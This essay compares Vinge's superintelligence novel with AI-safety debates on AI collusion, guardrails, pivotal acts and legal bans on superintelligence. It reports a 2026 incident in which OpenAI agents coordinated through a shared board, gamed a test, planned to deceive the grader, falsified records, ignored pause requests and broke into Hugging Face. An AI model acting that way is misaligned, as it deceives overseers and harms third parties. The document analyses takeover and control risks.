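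Kokotajlo answers with a comparison to OpenAI. Outside experts could list the best ways for OpenAI to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and he doubts that the company is doing any of their top ten. Some people would call this sinister and others an ordinary difference of opinion, so little would happen. He expects the same inside an AI company, where the system would fund impressive defensive projects but leave out the ones that could stop it. Lukas Finnveden objects that employees have far more power over their AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. He thinks that if the whole company were suspicious, its pressure would have a real effect. Kokotajlo accepts this, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted the system and only a few worried junior staff.

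Davidson's test is worth running, but like every check by a less capable judge, it can catch an AI missing an idea only if people can think of that idea without the AI's help.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues try to avoid the question of loyalty by proposing a "Scientist AI" that has no goals in the world. One part of it produces theories to explain what it observes, and another uses the theories to answer questions, stating how uncertain each answer is. It could serve as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent, estimating the probability that each proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is above a set limit.

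A guardrail with no goals has a large advantage over Old One because it can't be swayed by a bargain. But it still has to be very accurate, and the limit it sets on risk has to be very low. Suppose people allow each action up to a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. If an agent takes a million independent actions, each just under that limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

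The guardrail also controls only the agents that somebody has connected to it. If the researchers at the High Lab had built one independently of the archive, it might have stopped their machines from becoming the Blight. Once awake, the Blight would not have submitted its actions to the guardrail for approval. The proposal is therefore better suited to preventing a hostile superintelligence than to fighting one.

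### Why rivals might make a deal

As it dies, Old One tells Ravna that struggles among the Powers have "more angles than anything down here". It had trusted that the benefits of cooperation would keep the peace.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why such an expectation is reasonable. Suppose two rivals dispute something worth 100. The stronger has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would do each of them damage worth 10. The stronger can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and the weaker 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives the stronger between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than war, and a more destructive war would widen the range of possible deals.

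Fearon then asked why wars happen anyway. One reason is that each side has an incentive to hide what it knows about its own strength. Another is that the two sides may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement. The first reason fits the attack on Old One very well, since the Blight looked like a common perversion until it struck. The Blight may also have had no interest in sharing anything. Either way, Old One fights because its enemy won't bargain, and people can hardly rely on every hostile superintelligence to refuse a bargain.

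Human interests don't enter the calculation, so two superintelligences could divide up everything humans own and both be satisfied. This happens in the worse ending of *AI 2027*, where the American and Chinese systems, both misaligned, negotiate what the two governments believe is a peace treaty. The AIs design a common successor, Consensus-1, supposedly to enforce the treaty but actually to serve both AIs' aims at humanity's expense.

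The scenario's happier ending also includes a bargain, in which an American system loyal to its makers offers a misaligned Chinese rival a share of the resources in space in return for its cooperation. Bargaining may therefore be the best outcome for people if one of the parties really represents them.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently intelligent systems could coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, and that humans could not take part in such negotiations. If he is right, people who set these AIs against one another may be facing a single opponent.

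Commenters on Kokotajlo's post discuss whether people could break up an alliance of AIs by offering one of them a better deal. GideonF imagines three misaligned AIs that could each expect a third of the future. One of them might do better by helping humanity defeat the other two in exchange for 80 percent. Thane Ruthenis replies that people couldn't enforce such a deal, because the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them. They could ask it for tools to guarantee its good behaviour, but they couldn't trust those tools because the AI would have made them.

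Davidson is more optimistic because the AIs would be lying and breaking the law to seize power, which should make them wary of one another's promises. Revolutionaries often turn on their comrades. People can back their promises with courts and a record of honouring contracts. People may not need to offer much if an AI cares far less about its second galaxy than its first, and only one AI has to accept and report the others.

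Finnveden favours trying such deals but doesn't expect them to prevent a takeover reliably. He thinks it less than 50 percent likely that humans would offer enough, even if the offer would save them. An AI that always wanted more resources would refuse a small offer. He also expects the AIs to make sure that each keeps some bargaining power after the takeover, so that none has to rely on a promise. If one AI did accuse the others, people might not be able to tell whether to believe it.

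Ruthenis identifies the most serious difficulty, which is that an AI may have good reason to fear its rivals but no reason to keep its word to people once they are defeated. Old One died before the Blight was defeated, so it never had the chance to betray Ravna afterwards.

### Whether developers can prevent collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people are too quick to assume that superintelligent systems would conspire. In *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), he argues that collusion depends on conditions, many of which developers can choose. It is easiest among a few similar systems that share a history, communicate freely and can win by one sudden joint move. Developers could instead use many systems with different designs and training, give each a narrow task and limited information, and reward some for finding faults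 in the others' work.

A conspirator would then have to approach systems it knew little about, and any of them might expose it. Suppose a plot needs *n* systems to stay silent, and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60 percent for ten systems and 0.6 percent for a hundred. But a hundred copies of one model might all make the same decision, in which case they would be no more likely to expose the plot than a single copy.

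*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, gives some experimental support for using different designs. The researchers made a model favour owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained another copy of the same model on those lists. The copy then named owls as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent, although the numbers never referred to owls. The effect generally disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. The models were not cooperating, but the experiment shows that similar systems can influence one another through data that looks meaningless to people.

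Real diversity may be hard to get. Demski points out that even hundreds of AI companies would train their systems on similar data with similar methods. Drexler's conditions also apply only to the systems people set up, so they have no effect on a hostile system elsewhere unless it needs help from the ones people control.

### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI cooperated on a large scale against their developers' wishes. This happened by accident, without the controls of an experiment. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had meant each one to work alone. Many of them instead found one another through a piece of shared infrastructure, turned it into a message board, and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

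According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the habit began in training. On May 12 an agent left a note asking whether anyone had found a missing file, though it didn't expect an answer. Other agents found such notes and realized they could reply. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on some tasks, and it suspects they generalized this to tasks they were supposed to do alone. Severe cases became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

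One OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who responded to a security problem in early July did not understand its importance. Their repairs happened to wipe the message board. By July 8 the agents had built another.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what happened over the next five days. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, as well as the contents of the main message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

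They did so mainly to cheat on the test. Earlier OpenAI models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. Some were impossible. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work, but they believed that another AI would read their records and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They therefore organized large projects to deceive it, and attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had not included the check they feared, so these efforts did not improve their scores.

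One agent became a coordinator and gave out about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Of thirty agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. Some agents took part in experiments that could have ruined their own results, because the information would help the others. They also researched how to falsify their records. The investigators found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the records they evaluated.

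This counts against the idea that separate AIs will stay rivals just because they have separate tasks. Drexler expects potential conspirators to worry about who might expose them, but these agents greeted one another with delight. OpenAI says a security alert on July 19 started the investigation that uncovered them.

However, the conditions were close to the ones Drexler warns about. Copies of a single model carried out most of the attack, and many of them had the same goal. Some agents running on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, but no agents from a rival company did. OpenAI had not assigned any of the agents to monitor the others. The incident doesn't show what would have happened if some of the agents had been different models rewarded for reporting cheating.

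The agents also didn't act as a single mind. They got in one another's way and sometimes ignored requests to pause. One agent recognized that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems and stopped, but another then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. OpenAI thinks the agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. A defender with this weakness could accept goals from the enemy and end up working for it without deciding to change sides.

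The investigation has limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, though the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. They relied heavily on AI systems to read the records, and they say those systems were often unreliable. They studied only agents that had used the message board. These were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, perhaps because most of the others never found the board.

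Fortune (2026) reported another case that summer, in which OpenAI agents also used a public wiki as a message board, and compared it to the Hugging Face incident. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents noticed on June 19 that a moderator was deleting their pages in alphabetical order, and they made backup copies under names that would come last. He inferred from their messages that they had a time limit, which gave them a reason to leave things for one another. The agents didn't need a grand plan or any dislike of people to begin cooperating, since cooperation was useful and the only obstacle was a rule.

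### Whether people would survive the fight

Relay is the novel's clearest example of how a war between superintelligences harms bystanders. Old One calls the attack on the hub "a deadly diversion" from the real fight in the Transcend, yet it kills nearly everyone at Relay. From orbit, Ravna and the Riders hear only automatic voices calling for medical help from the planet below. Their own side then does far more damage with the surge.

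Buterin says a full biological war involving AI would still be extremely dangerous, and he hopes it never starts. An AI that already has a comfortable position in the world has a lot to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure might deter it. This argument is sensible for a cautious AI that is doing well, but weaker if the AI expects people to replace it soon, since it would then lose its position by waiting. Deterrence would not have stopped the Blight, which attacked one Power after another.

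His defences also depend on three conditions. Local authorities must run much of the world's physical security, and they must not all be controlled by the hostile AI. The AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once. It must also not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. Finnveden thinks local police forces could hardly match a national military run by AI. Governments might buy AIs from several companies so that different AIs controlled different units, but he fears the AIs would all be misaligned and would collude.

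Kokotajlo admits that reality would probably be messier than the quick massacre in *AI 2027*. He accepts that good preparation might prevent the massacre, but doesn't think this would be enough to win. Even if France could protect its power grid from a superintelligent hacker, it would still have to defeat an enormous robot army from American and Chinese factories.

Computer security may decide whether there is a fight at all. Many experts think attackers will always have the advantage, but Buterin expects defenders to win in the long run, because developers with equally good AI could find the flaws in their software before releasing it. His evidence is a falling trend in programming errors that he got from an AI research tool, which is thin support for such a large claim. He argues better against the scenario itself, saying that if a hundred million superintelligent copies can't write secure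 code, then superintelligence is less powerful than the scenario describes.

He also expects attackers to do well at first, and the events of July 2026 support this. The agents exploited flaws that the software's owners had not known about, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have similar abilities soon. Good defences may come too late for whoever is attacked first. As the Blight's microscopic agents destroy the hub's automation, Grondr tells Ravna in his last call that Relay would be stronger than the attacking fleet, "but we're rotting from the inside".

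## Stopping every superintelligence with a single act

The Countermeasure moves the Slow Zone over the space where the Blight lives. No superintelligence can run in the Slow Zone, however clever it is, so the Countermeasure doesn't have to outwit the Blight. For the same reason, it can't spare anyone. The surge would probably have killed a kindly Power in that region too, even one that had spent the past ten years protecting the peoples below it.

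People who fear real superintelligence have argued over whether somebody should try something similar to end the danger from all such machines at once. Vinge finished the novel long before that argument began. Eliezer Yudkowsky doesn't mention the book in his definition of the idea, and neither does Andrew Critch in his well-known criticism of it, so the comparison is a reader's and isn't evidence of what Vinge intended.

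### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky calls such an action a pivotal act. *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a website he helped found, applies the term to actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Most people use it more narrowly, for a single action that prevents anyone from later building a hostile superintelligence, or prevents one from winning.

The standard is deliberately hard to meet, because without it researchers could call almost any work on AI important, including a paper about who is liable when a factory machine crushes a worker. Even curing cancer doesn't count, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged.

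The entry compares AI research to dealing from a deck of cards in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are disastrous ones. Slowing the deal by one percent isn't pivotal. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be highly desirable, but it isn't pivotal either, because the game would go on much as before. Changing the remaining aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red would be pivotal. The deck might also hold a Joker that permanently prevents anyone from drawing an ace. That card would matter enormously, but it would not necessarily be good, since it rules out the red aces as well.

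Yudkowsky hoped that a limited machine could perform a pivotal act. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine with at least human ability across most kinds of thinking. A "Task AGI" would use that ability only for particular jobs its operators gave it. One job on his list is to prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising, preferably only for a time and with "acceptable amounts of collateral damage". Such a machine might be much safer to build than one with aims of its own, but most jobs worth giving it seem to need general intelligence. It is easy to make something perfectly safe that can't perform a pivotal act, and the entry gives Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it as examples.

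### The Countermeasure against the definition

Nobody can apply the billion-year test to a real action, but someone in the novel almost could, because the Countermeasure ended the Blight's first reign and the Blight did not return for about five billion years. The second surge may not last as long. If the Zones keep shrinking at the speed Finney used, Ravna's estimates of how deep Tines' World now lies would return it to the Beyond in half a billion to fifteen billion years.

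The Countermeasure is less effective at preventing the Blight's return. The first surge left copies of the Blight's recipe in the archives, which the Straumers later used to wake it. The second leaves much of the galaxy's Beyond and Transcend untouched, where superintelligences can still operate and other copies of the recipe may be stored. A young race on the far side of the galaxy could open another archive and wake the Blight again.

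The Countermeasure comes close to Yudkowsky's limited machine, since it has one function and no wishes. But it lacks the general ability to do the job and can't even aim. The godshatter, a remnant of Old One, has to aim it, and Old One's goodwill was doubtful. Together they have the same problem that Yudkowsky describes in a single machine, because the Countermeasure was safe to trust but needed a guide, and nobody knew whether the godshatter was safe to trust.

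Even the mindless part was dangerous, as its misfire during the voyage showed. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that there is no "pivotal weak act", one that a machine could perform while too weak to be dangerous. Preventing every other AGI takes a great deal of power, he writes, and "nothing which can do that is passively safe in virtue of its weakness". The Countermeasure is an extreme example, since it hardly thinks at all and is dangerous because of what it can move.

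Yudkowsky's own example of a strong enough act is to burn all GPUs, the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. He offers it to show how much force is needed, not as the plan he would choose. Of the real suggestions, it most resembles the surge, because it would stop the most careful project along with the most reckless. But people could make new GPUs, so the effect would be temporary, as Yudkowsky preferred. The surge's effect is not temporary, and whether its collateral damage was acceptable depends on how long the Blight would otherwise have lasted.

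### Critch's objections and the replies

Critch, an AI researcher, agrees with much of the case for a pivotal act. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if somebody builds a safe one and the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) he denies that the first developer should therefore use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware, because the developer doesn't have to act alone. Well before it has AGI, it will probably have other surprising abilities. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who didn't believe in the danger, and they could then help to regulate AGI.

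Critch also thinks the plan does harm even if nobody carries it out. Staff change jobs, so rival companies would hear about it, fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and race harder. The team would need recruits who could tolerate being at odds with the rest of the world, and its members would start to suspect one another as it grew. If the team got a powerful machine, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could interfere, and the machine might be deceiving them about its goals.

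Much of this happens in the novel. Limmende fears that Pham will end up with the prize to himself, and Pham acts in a hurry, relying on a piece of Old One that he can't inspect. Critch's point about provoking rivals applies less well, because the Blight was already killing Powers and taking over civilizations, and a threat could hardly make it more hostile. Rival companies, by contrast, might have cooperated if nobody had frightened them.

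Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable runaway AI in an emergency, such as devices that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but that AI companies should not be the ones planning to build them. The makers of the Countermeasure meet this condition as far as anyone can tell, since nobody in the book sees them competing for the Beyond. But they left the decision to use it to whoever could get it working.

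In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he suggests reaching the same result through a pivotal process. Several states and companies would each build part of an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters to shut down any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. They could install it piece by piece, so nobody would have to change the whole world at once.

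Yudkowsky objected in a reply to the post, asking about the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He said that he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank that such acts are scary, and that Critch's proposal sounded gentler only because it was vaguer.

A commenter on the first post objected that most organizations in 2022 were not worried about AI, and that calling something the UN's job does little good if you can't get the UN to care. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the commenter wrote. Critch and his opponents disagree mainly about whether anyone can persuade governments in time. In his second post, Critch calls the shared process more practical as well as safer, since it would alarm fewer people and wouldn't need a team willing to attack other companies.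 But he doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

Another commenter thought the two sides were describing ends of a scale. Unlimited technical ability or unlimited political power would be enough alone, but any realistic plan needs some of both. Critch liked this idea. Pham is very near the technical end, since he uses a device from beyond the Powers without anyone's permission.

Events have since partly supported Critch's view. In September 2026, Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that AI industry leaders were urging Congress to impose limits and that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had publicly supported a ban. Outsiders were easier to interest than the pessimists of 2022 expected, but an enforced agreement is still a long way off.

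One reader of the second post also argued that a system able to recognize rogue AI would have to be complex, take in a lot of data and accept regular software updates, so a superhuman hacker could probably break into it. Another compared a pulse emitter to a missile and asked what would happen after a false alarm, or if the suspected machine was in Russia or China. The Slow Zone avoids both problems because it stops every advanced mind without checking which ones are dangerous. A limit that spared harmless minds would need a system to identify them, and the Blight was very good at corrupting such systems.

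### Two treaties and a bill

Some people have proposed creating something like a Slow Zone by law. Developers train the most capable models on many thousands of specialized chips that only a few companies can make, so governments could in principle find the chips and limit their use.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares urge a worldwide halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest a limit, as low as eight of the best GPUs of 2024, on the chips anyone could own without international monitoring. They would also outlaw publishing research into more powerful AI, and want governments to be ready to destroy an illegal data centre by force. A note in the draft treaty on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, advises governments against starting with smaller steps and keeping a halt as a later option, because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand". Like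 Critch, Yudkowsky and Soares want many governments to act together, but unlike him, they oppose doing so gradually.

Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has its own draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the number of arithmetic operations anyone may use to train a model and track AI chips to check that nobody exceeds the cap. The coalition would also stop research that leads toward superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. People would keep the safe AI applications they already have.

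The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas. It has not become law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. Individuals who break the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which ends their legal existence.

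| | Who enforces it | Whether people can undo it | What people lose | Who consents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surge | The physics of the Slow Zone | No known way | All technology that works only above the Slow Zone | None of the peoples it engulfs |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | An international authority and the governments behind it, by force if necessary | Yes, if governments agree | Large private stocks of AI chips, and new research into stronger AI | Governments that sign |
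| MIRI's draft agreement | A coalition led by the US and China | Yes, and it is meant to end when AI development is safe | Larger training runs and dangerous research | Governments that join |
| The US bill | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence and the courts | Yes, Congress could repeal it | AI at or above human level, and perhaps some models already in use | Americans, through Congress |

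How much people would lose under the US bill depends on its unusually broad definitions. Its sponsors count a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. In the novel, machines match human intelligence in the Beyond and far exceed it only in the Transcend, so a ban on minds much greater than ours would leave us with something like the Beyond. Because the bill's definition also covers machines that only match us, it would put us nearer to the Slow Zone.

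The bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include deceiving people, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, modifying their own functions, and automating AI research or greatly speeding it up. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say in their own press release that current models are automating research to build smarter AI. If they are right, the bill would ban models that people already use. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. In November he also called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. That would restrict users less, but the term appears only once in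 the larger bill and is never defined, so the drafters of a skinny bill would have to decide how much AI help with research is too much.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, objects mainly to the ban being permanent and unilateral, and says he could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting several years. Permanence matters less than it may seem, since a later Congress could repeal the law, whereas nobody on Tines' World can undo the surge. His objection to one country acting alone is harder to answer. The sponsors want the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements, but other countries would be free to continue in the meantime.

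All three proposals involve much more consent than the surge did, since legislators can hold hearings and voters can remove legislators. But under either treaty, governments would consent on behalf of people who might have wanted what AI could bring, such as patients hoping for a cure. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want would also bind governments that never signed it, if its members were willing to bomb a data centre in a country that refused.

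### Where the comparison fails

Unlike the Slow Zone, treaties need inspections, because governments don't trust one another. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI discusses how hard it is to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. He compares the checks he wants with those in the START treaties, under which the United States and Russia verified cuts to each other's nuclear weapons.

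A legal limit on computing can also lose its force while everyone obeys it, whereas no programmer, however clever, can make a Power run in the Slow Zone. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁴ operations, and each year programmers learn to get the same results with a third of the computing. After four years, a lawful project could build what would have taken 3⁴ = 81 times the cap at the start. To keep the limit equally strict, governments would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year or stop people from finding the improvements, which is one reason to restrict research as well as chips. In the version they published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues judge that their agreement would be enough if governments adopted it now, but warn that advances in AI could weaken it.

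Countries can also cheat on a treaty or refuse to join it, an option nobody inside the surge has. MIRI's Technical Governance Team replies that a coalition controlling the advanced chips, the factories that make them and the large cloud services could detect and deter most attempts to build superintelligence elsewhere. That is plausible while superintelligence requires scarce chips, but less so if common ones ever become enough.

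The Slowness protects everyone inside it in a way that no treaty could protect us. If somebody outside the surge wakes another Blight, it still won't be able to think on Tines' World. But a superintelligence built secretly in one country would work just as well in all the others, so a single defector can make a treaty fail completely.

On the other hand, a treaty doesn't kill anyone just by coming into force. The surge cut off machines that people needed to breathe, while MIRI's draft would mostly take away technology that nobody has yet. People could still die if governments fought over a data centre, or if patients were left waiting for drugs that stronger AI would have found. Scher said in his talk that an ideal treaty would sacrifice very little and admitted that his doesn't entirely manage it. Delay would also increase the harm, because if hospitals and power companies come to depend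 on AI that a later treaty bans, shutting it down would be more like the surge.

Delay is also dangerous because it may leave nobody able to destroy a superintelligence. The US bill, which would have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, assumes that somebody still can. The Countermeasure worked even though the Blight had been awake for more than a year and had killed several Powers. Chip limits and inspections would come far too late against such an enemy, because it would have no reason to let inspectors in.
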